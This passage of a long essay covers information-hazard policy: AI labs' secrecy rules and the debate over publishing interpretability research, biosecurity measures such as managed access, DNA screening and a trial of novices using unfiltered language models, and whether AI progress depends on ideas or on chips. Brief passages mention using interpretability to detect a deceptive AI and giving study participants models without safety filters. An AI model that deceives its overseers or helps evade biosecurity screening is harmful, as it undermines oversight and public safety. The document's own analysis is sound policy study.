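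Conjecture based its policy on the chance that everyone who knows a secret will keep it. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. If only five people know a secret, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five do is 77%. Conjecture therefore gave every project one of three labels.

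| Label | Who may know | How a project moves to the next label down |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation | Every project member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

The coordinator, at first Leahy, had access to every secret and private project. When a project began, the coordinator and the project's leader discussed what it covered, who already knew about it and who needed to know, and then chose a label. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal.

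Each secret or private project had an access document that listed the people or groups who knew about it and any facts they could discuss more widely. To add someone to a secret project, a member first asked the project leader and then gave the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settled disputes and could veto an addition even if everyone else agreed. Members were supposed to share sensitive information in conversation rather than in writing when they could. Anyone who leaked a secret deliberately, including a senior manager, would lose their job. The coordinator decided whether a leak had been deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case his deputy did.

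The policy also tried to prevent attention hazards. Employees were not supposed to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because this could lead others to take the technique more seriously.

But the policy had no rule for deciding what was hazardous. It gave examples, such as code or theories that speed up training, and said that a new project should start as secret if it could "conceivably" lead to more capable AI. That standard could cover almost any study of how neural networks work. Conjecture promised to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. The US biosecurity board's warning signs for bird flu research had also left room for disagreement, but they gave reviewers specific points to argue about.

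Without a test, the outcome depended on the defaults, which favoured secrecy. One employee could ask to make a project secret, but everyone on the project had to agree to relax that secrecy, so a single mistaken objection could block a harmless release. Conjecture deliberately chose this bias because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It also warned that secrecy could isolate employees who relied on their coworkers for company, and that a lonely or stressed person was more likely to leak.

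### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Conjecture's rules applied to one company. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, made six recommendations for the whole field. It asked individual researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work when they published it. It asked research leaders to consider harms early in a project and to praise researchers who pointed them out. It also asked conferences and journals to consider possible harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

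The Partnership considered borrowing coordinated disclosure from software security, but saw that AI researchers often have nobody to notify. Someone who discovers how to make realistic fake videos, for example, has found a weakness in human eyesight. They could tell researchers working on detection, but anyone can claim to be one, and asking around may reveal that the technique exists.

It also described several ways to release research gradually. A group can wait until safeguards are ready, publish weaker versions first as OpenAI did, announce a date in advance, or hold a result until some event, such as a rival nearing the same discovery. Researchers can also share a finished model with a few experts, or publish an insight without the model.

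Many of these measures work only if others cooperate. If a company delays a product to make it safer, a competitor may launch a similar one first. A conference may reject a paper because its authors withheld their data, and a talented young researcher may prefer an employer who lets her publish everything. The Partnership also noted that researchers had no way to register a withheld discovery and get credit for it later. Breit's committee had given physicists a way to do this in 1940. The Partnership's recommendations were voluntary and did not create such a register. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had already begun to require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and a year later it moved the question into a checklist.

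### What critics objected to

By 2023 some alignment researchers thought secrecy was doing more harm than good. Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, had entered the field convinced that secrecy was necessary. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he argued that researchers were keeping far too much secret, though they should still withhold something like a technique that trains AI a hundred times faster.

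Millidge complained, among other things, that secrecy slows safety research more than capabilities research. Far more people work on capabilities, and in 2023 most of them still shared their results freely. They also learn more quickly whether an idea works. Alignment is a small field that needs newcomers, and secrecy keeps them out. Millidge pointed out that Albert Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he did his early work, could have done little if a few professors had circulated all theoretical physics privately.

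Suppose that 1,000 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers are looking for the same idea, and that each has a 1% chance per year of finding it. The capabilities researchers can expect to find it in about five weeks. If only the safety researchers are looking, the expected wait is ten years. Withholding an idea therefore achieves little if both groups are looking for it, and can delay safety research for years if only safety researchers are. Withholding is more useful when an idea would help capabilities researchers but they are not looking for it, as with the attack on ciphers that IBM kept secret in the 1970s. MIRI hoped to find concepts far from the mainstream, so its nondisclosure policy made more sense for its own work than it would for most alignment research.

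Another complaint was that ideas kept secret don't get corrected. Millidge had often heard people call an idea extremely dangerous, and later learned that it had been in the AI literature for years with mixed results. He thought the fear of danger kept people from finding this out. Someone who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to search the literature, and colleagues may disapprove of testing it because that would be capabilities research. Many simple ideas that seem new are ones that graduate students have tried without success and never written up. Secrecy about botulinum toxin "type H" had similarly hindered correction.

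Millidge also thought that secrecy makes the secret-holder look good. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless without seeing it. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. A dishonest leader can defend any decision by saying that the reasons are too dangerous to share, or use secrecy rules against whistleblowers. Conjecture's policy could have been used against whistleblowers in this way because the person who knew every secret also judged whether a leak was deliberate, although the policy allowed outside review when a senior manager was accused.

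These observations are Millidge's alone, and he did not count cases. He could judge only the ideas that people eventually showed him, which may have been the less dangerous ones. His general account of science also has exceptions. Claude Shannon, for example, worked out most of information theory almost alone. A field that depends on a few such insights would lose less by restricting them to a small group.

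Millidge proposed that people call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence that:

- it advances capabilities by more than a typical NeurIPS paper
- it works on real AI systems at scale
- the field does not already know it
- it has no implications for safety.

This would eliminate most of the false alarms he described, but it would permit too little secrecy. Fermi's 1940 measurement of graphite would have failed the second condition, because nobody had yet built a working reactor. To satisfy that condition, a researcher might have to develop a dangerous technique before being allowed to hide it. The last condition would permit publishing almost any result with some use in safety, however much it helped capabilities.

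### Whether to publish interpretability research

That last condition matters most for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations a network performs, and alignment researchers hope to use it to detect an AI system that is deceiving people. But engineers who understand a machine can usually also improve it.

In 2023, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined whether to publish interpretability research. They thought publishing brought feedback, recruits and academic respect, and was probably good as long as it did not help capabilities more than alignment. Interpretability research had seldom helped capabilities until then, since most advances had come from broad intuitions and trial and error. But they suspected this was because interpretability was still too primitive to be useful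 for anything. They expected its benefits for safety and for capabilities to grow together as the tools improved.

They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability research had been a core motivation. Both drew on work by the AI company Anthropic on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If the text has already mentioned Niels Bohr, an induction head helps the model predict "Bohr" the next time it reads "Niels". One of the papers, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used tests based on this behaviour to find why a type of network that needs less computation was worse at language, and then redesigned it to recall earlier words better.

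A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* wrote that worries about that paper had helped start Hobbhahn and Chan's discussion, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much. The case study judged that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer. It still concluded that most good interpretability research should not be published, because the papers showed that understanding a system can lead to improvements in it.

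Hobbhahn and Chan preferred to match the audience to the risk. Researchers could send a fundamental insight to a few trusted colleagues first, post a less sensitive one on a forum for alignment researchers, and submit routine work to a conference. They thought there was very little risk in reporting another example of a known mechanism, or in most methods for detecting whether a network has learned a particular concept. They warned that a record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few findings probably have most of the impact.

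They also asked colleagues, whose opinions differed widely. Richard Ngo thought that publishing almost all of this research was clearly good, and that the field had more important things to worry about. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, opposed secrecy because he wanted a large field that included academics. He and Stephen Casper both thought that if a project was too dangerous to publish, researchers should usually choose a different one. Lucius Bushnaq was less optimistic. He thought that anyone who understood networks well enough to detect deception would probably also know how to build much better ones, and he wanted organisations to set up confidentiality agreements before that happened.

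A comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* proposed a simpler rule. Researchers should withhold a result if they have a specific reason to expect danger, as physicists did with fission, but not because of a general unease about interpretability. This rule would avoid the vagueness of Conjecture's default, but it would miss some dangerous results, such as the step towards plutonium that McMillan and Abelson published in 1940.

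Later developments suggest that the effect on capabilities was real but hard to measure. Researchers built on *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to create Mamba, and several companies have since released models that combine Mamba with conventional components. This is more influence than the case study predicted. However, work on this type of network began before anyone described induction heads, and its designers might have found the same weakness another way. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits studies of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, and engineers would do much of that regardless of what alignment researchers published.

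In practice, research groups mostly chose to publish. Anthropic has said it considers each release separately and has a formal review for difficult cases, but it has continued to publish interpretability research, as have academics and other companies.

### Which policies remain in 2026

MIRI may still have its nondisclosure policy, but it now does much less research that the policy could cover. Its recent updates are about policy work and advocacy, and they do not mention nondisclosure. The employee who answered the donor said that MIRI had adopted closed research "years ago" and did not say that it had stopped.

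It is unclear whether Conjecture still uses its labels and access lists, or whether it ever wrote the missing guidelines. The Partnership on AI still offers its recommendations for voluntary use. OpenAI ended its experiment with GPT-2 in 2019. The following year it offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an online service, so customers could use it without getting a copy. AI companies have since become much more secretive about their methods, but they also have commercial reasons for this.

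## 2019 to 2026: limited access to dangerous biological findings

The AI groups that withheld their work had few ways to share it beyond a small circle of trusted colleagues. Biologists had faced the same problem with the H5N1 bird flu papers, and some began to look for options between publishing findings and keeping them secret. Gregory Lewis and four colleagues explained why in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, first published online in late 2018. They argued that biosecurity rules still focused on materials, such as samples of dangerous microbes, although information was becoming the greater worry.

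### Who might misuse a finding

Lewis and colleagues objected to treating the problem as a single scale from openness to secrecy. How open to be depends partly on who might misuse the information. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, scientists can share an easily discovered result widely, because those states probably know it already or soon will. If the likely attackers are many unskilled people, publicising the same result can be dangerous, because many of them could never have found it themselves. The argument that someone else will discover it anyway is therefore much stronger when the likely attackers are sophisticated states than when they are unskilled people.

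Their hardest example was mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. The result suggested that someone might make a smallpox virus that the vaccine would not stop. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Others thought it had only helped people who might want to cause harm. Another group at the same institution said the researchers could have predicted the result and should not have done the experiment.

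Lewis and colleagues offered several rules of thumb for judging such cases. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the one hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Information is also more hazardous if it can make up for something else the attacker lacks. The danger can grow after publication, as it did for virus genomes when it became possible to build viruses from synthetic DNA. Lewis and colleagues advised caution when scientists are unsure how dangerous a finding is, since underestimating a catastrophe usually does more harm than overestimating one. But they thought too much caution could backfire, as with botulinum toxin "type H".

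One way to help defenders more than attackers, they suggested, is managed access, which means giving sensitive findings or tools only to vetted users.

### Whether knowledge is what attackers lack

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that written knowledge was often not enough to reproduce earlier biological work. She drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the 1980s the Soviet Union wanted a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to mass-produce an anthrax weapon. The plant had written procedures and help from experienced specialists, but it still took several years to succeed. Ouagrham-Gormley argued that organisation mattered as much as individual skill. Microbes behave unpredictably, so people with different specialities have to solve problems together, and secret programmes make this harder by keeping staff apart.

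Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) examined, among other cases, the laboratory that built poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. Vogel found that the work relied on skills that the laboratory's members had developed over years and taught one another in person. Many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that anyone with the sequence could make the virus.

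The best-known bioterrorism programme also failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

These cases support what MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded about nuclear weapons design. But they happened before laboratories could buy many difficult steps as kits or services. The 2001 anthrax letters, which the US government blamed on a single scientist, are also a counterexample to the idea that an attacker needs a large organisation.

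### A trial with 153 novices

A language model might supply some of the missing skill, because a novice can describe a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

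The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Their five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

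Other results mostly favoured AI. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

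The trial also bears on how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Videos can convey some of what Collins said people could learn only by being shown. The novices found it much harder to join pieces of DNA correctly, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials for that task.

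Those mistakes are one reason the result may not apply to newer models. A model that makes fewer of them might help more, even if it is no better at teaching manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate or applying its result to AI systems connected to tools that automate laboratory work. No comparable trial of 2026 models is publicly known. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the work was easier than a real attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

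### Warning about mirror life before it exists

If scientists foresee a danger early enough, they can discuss it openly before anyone is able to cause it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues) discussed such a danger in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

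The immune system recognises many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) summarises the 300-page technical report that accompanied the warning. The report concluded, while acknowledging uncertainty, that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive some plants and animals to extinction. It covered both deliberate and accidental routes to disaster, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

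In an article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists behind the warning estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take 10 to 30 years, and said that some of their co-signatories had spent years working towards one. This is a strong reason for a public warning, because the people most likely to create the danger were well-meaning researchers who had not recognised it, and a private message could not have reached all of them or the agencies that might fund them. It was also easier for scientists to stop because nobody had yet built a mirror bacterium.

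But the warning is also an attention hazard, since a hostile government now has a decade or more to consider the idea. The value of the warning depends on whether scientists and governments use that time to prevent the work. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules, notes that no government had yet passed a law against such research and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

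### Managed access to protein designs

AI protein design tools posed a more immediate problem because they can produce a protein that may do the same thing as a known toxin but has a substantially different sequence. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences, and an order for such a protein's DNA could pass that check. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a "key choke point" because that is where a digital design becomes a physical object.

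Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 hazardous proteins, working entirely on computers, and found that DNA screening software missed many of them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). Before publishing, they told DNA companies and the makers of the software about the problem, and some of the makers improved their programs. The improved versions still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

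The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 without the most sensitive data and code. The research team gave these to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Anyone who wants them must explain who they are and what they intend to do, and experts review the request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and some users have to sign a confidentiality agreement. IBBIS can also release material later if it no longer seems dangerous.

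No system of this kind had existed during the H5N1 dispute. The protein researchers had several advantages. They arranged access before the paper came out, and they relied on a private organisation, so no government had to decide which foreign scientists to trust. They could also warn people able to fix the problem, as in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called established practice in cybersecurity "an excellent starting point", but noted that companies would eventually have to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous.

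Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that from 13 October 2026 a US federal standard would expect DNA synthesis companies to catch sequences based on what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. As of 2 October, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Companies will probably need more data of the kind that IBBIS restricts in order to judge a protein's function. Screening also does not affect orders placed with companies that do not screen.

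*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* proposes that people who find such weaknesses take the fewest possible steps towards a real hazard. In general, they should not make a dangerous sequence to prove that the software missed it. Making one could be a crime even if the researcher meant well, and attackers would learn more from a successful demonstration than from a theoretical argument. The custom in software security is the opposite, and a working attack has often persuaded a company to act. Wittmann and colleagues followed the more cautious approach, so they did not learn how many of their designs would really have been toxic.

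### Leaving viruses out of training data

Developers can also try to build a tool that lacks a dangerous ability. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, because they planned to let anyone download it and would then have no way to supervise its users or take it back. As they had hoped, the model performed poorly on those viruses.

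With this approach, nobody has to decide who deserves access, since everyone gets the same model. But many of the missing genomes are in public databases, and a skilled group with enough computing power could train its own copy on them. Excluding the data therefore adds some work for experts and is a greater obstacle for everyone else. It also makes the model less useful to scientists developing vaccines and antiviral drugs.

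*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes verifying the people who use biological AI tools instead of relying on restrictions built into the models. It argues that keyword filters are easy to get around and suit biology badly, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. Verification would let legitimate users have a more capable tool. However, verification works only while a company runs the tool on its own computers, so it could not control who uses a model that people can download, such as Evo 2.

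### American rules since 2024

The US government has moved from reviewing risky experiments towards refusing to fund them. The *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (United States Government, 2024) combined several earlier sets of rules. It required review of federally funded research that someone could misapply or that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It kept the goal of open communication and offered only voluntary guidance on purely computational research. Institutions had a year to prepare.

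On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It blamed the previous administration for weak oversight of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also led agencies to suspend work that might qualify as dangerous. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, welcomed parts of the order but thought it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

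The science office missed its September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

The new United States Government policy (2026) lists seven outcomes, most of which resemble the experiments of concern in the 2004 Fink report. Fink's committee had asked for review, but the new policy prohibits federal funding if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. If an outcome is merely possible, a single independent body must review the proposal, normally within 90 days, and confirm that the ban does not apply.

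The policy also requires a scientist who unexpectedly produces a prohibited result to stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist or the institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report such a result. Stopping and reporting would help contain a dangerous microbe, but the scientist would still know how it was made.

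The rules for that knowledge are much looser. The policy lists an "information hazard" as one kind of serious harm, and a plan for reducing a project's risks can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. But the policy only suggests that journals consider setting up special reviews. It also exempts purely computational research, even research that designs a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor such work instead. The government is in effect assuming that turning a design into an organism will remain difficult, which makes screening DNA orders more important.

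Scientists have criticised the policy mainly for being vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's opening section says that no circumstances justify the most dangerous research, but a footnote tells officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, told reporters in an account carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint about the policy's broad categories in ASM (2026).

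The suspended projects give these complaints some support. According to 虎嗅网, forty projects that agencies paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the new reviews.

Like the 2012 rules, the policy cannot forbid work at institutions that take no federal money. Jones Day (2026) notes that only a new law could stop all such research. Privately funded work like the horsepox project could still fall outside the policy.

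### Secrecy and criticism within biosecurity

Some people who work on preventing catastrophic pandemics complain that caution about information hazards has made their field hard to criticise. Senior experts disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers often cannot learn the rules without asking questions that might break them. Many therefore defer to a few senior people, particularly at funding organisations, and keep to a short list of projects that everyone considers safe to discuss.

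One such project is stockpiling protective equipment. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and last only about five years. To decide whether this is worthwhile, a government would need to know what kind of pandemic the respirators are for and how likely it is. Advocates who consider those details too dangerous to share are asking officials to take the most important part of the argument on trust, and outsiders may reasonably suspect that that part is weak.

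A grantmaker who replied to this complaint agreed that the field was too opaque, but thought fear of information hazards was only one cause. Organisations also keep quiet because explaining decisions takes time, or to protect their reputations and relationships with donors. They could be more open in these cases without helping an attacker. For sensitive questions, critics have suggested a written guide to what people may discuss, an expert whom newcomers can ask in confidence, and a private forum for vetted members.

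Managed access can also let outsiders check a secret argument. In 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a risk report by Anthropic, and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A reviewer with this access can find mistakes that readers of the public version could not. But Anthropic had to agree to the access, and those readers still have to trust SecureBio's judgement.

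## 2024 to 2026: whether AI progress is held back by ideas or by chips

A dangerous protein design does no harm until somebody makes the protein, so DNA companies are a useful place for a check. In AI the physical input is compute, and governments that want to slow a rival have mostly restricted sales of advanced chips. These restrictions work best if AI progress is limited by hardware. If better ideas let developers manage with fewer chips, progress is at least partly limited by ideas, and the ideas may need protecting too.

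### Getting the same result with less compute

Training a language model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. A better network design, training method or collection of text lets a developer get a better model from the same number of operations, or an equally good one from fewer. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast algorithms improved, using data on more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The data cover each model's size, date, amount of training text and how well it predicted standard passages. The paper fits an equation in which errors shrink as models and their training texts grow, and each passing year has the same effect as making both somewhat larger. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight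 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

At this rate, a result that takes C chips today will take C × 2^(−t/8) chips after t months, with the same training time. A result that first took 1,000 chips would take about 350 after one year, 125 after two and 16 after four. A rule that let anyone own a small number of chips would therefore become weaker every year.

The trend implies a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain if extended from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and had not observed a gain that large in their data. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it probably contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

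Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho guessed that the compute needed is now falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. He also took seriously Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 paper's growth rate could be as much as nine times too high, because the paper assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

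### How much hardware the ideas needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop such improvements. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best models that anyone could download when they came out, and both companies had described the training in detail.

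For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and noted the capacity of the hardware. Both figures could be small, as they were for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight of the chips available in 2017. Together these chips had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A single H100 at full speed could do all the operations in the Transformer paper in about 11 hours.

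| Innovation | Year | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, a network design | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, a way to split training across many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same calculation | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and training text | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
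| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing operations, because they produced exactly the same result faster and could be checked without training a whole model. But some of these, such as ZeRO, needed many chips for a short time.

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. The share was also about half if they could use no more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

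However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thought a limit at that level might slow research.

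Barnett's figures cover only published experiments. Researchers usually also try many variants that fail, and others may later use far more compute to confirm that an innovation works in a large model, so the total compute used was higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise, so the figures do not show the minimum compute they needed. Barnett also could not include whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had discovered and kept secret.

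The estimate for eight H100s is less certain than the one for total operations, because Barnett's table has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The 13 without figures include six of the seven that used the most operations, and one of those six is the Chinchilla scaling laws. Eight H100s could have done that work in about five months at full speed, or about a year at the speeds that training usually achieves. A group willing to wait that long could have completed one such project, but not a series of them.

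### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the techniques behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. In small models, most techniques reduced the compute by less than half. All the tested techniques together, including the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would give a factor of 21.7, so their benefits overlapped. Including published estimates for techniques they did not test raised the total to only about 76.

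They then looked for techniques that save more compute in larger models. They compared Transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach modest performance, and 29 times as much to reach better performance. In both designs, the avoidable part of the error falls roughly as C^(−b), where C is compute. The exponent b is larger for the Transformer, so its advantage grows with C.

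The Chinchilla rule was another improvement that depended on scale. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, which wasted more compute in larger projects.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the amount of compute developers typically used in 2023. At that scale, they estimated that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together these give a factor of about 3,360. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply. The older estimate is 6.5 times larger, and better training text, untested techniques or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

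The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest model in these experiments was less than a quarter the size of the smallest GPT-2, and Epoch AI objected that the argument needs the trend to hold over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and have made no such effort for LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are.

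Training text may also matter more than these experiments could show. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warned against concluding that methods had mattered less, since many methods mainly kept very large training runs from breaking down. They also thought careful filtering might help large models less, because large models have room to absorb poor text along with the good.

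### Discovering an idea and profiting from it

Barnett thought that limits on compute would not slow algorithmic progress much, while Gundlach and colleagues thought they might slow it substantially. Most of this disagreement disappears if the compute needed to discover an idea is separated from the compute needed to benefit from it. The Transformer's inventors needed only eight chips to discover it, but only developers with far more compute could use it to reduce their compute needs by a factor of several hundred.

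*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-dependent if its main benefits appear at large scale, wherever someone first thought of it. In tests on small models, compute-dependent techniques at first performed worse than older methods and caught up only as the models grew. Other techniques worked at both sizes tested, and together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5.

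Some ideas also take a lot of compute to discover. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute can hinder discovery, because a researcher who tests an idea only in a small model may discard it just because the model is small. The Chinchilla rule, for example, replaced an earlier rule from OpenAI that was wrong partly because OpenAI's experiments had been too small. The work behind the Chinchilla rule used about 2,600 times as many operations as the Transformer paper. Small experiments also often make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

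AI research is therefore limited by insight mainly for companies that already have a great deal of compute, much as building a TEA laser was for a physicist with a stocked laboratory. A company like this can immediately use a compute-dependent technique it learns from a rival. A small group would gain much less from it. The group would gain more from a technique that works at every scale, or from well-filtered text, which can be most valuable in a small model.

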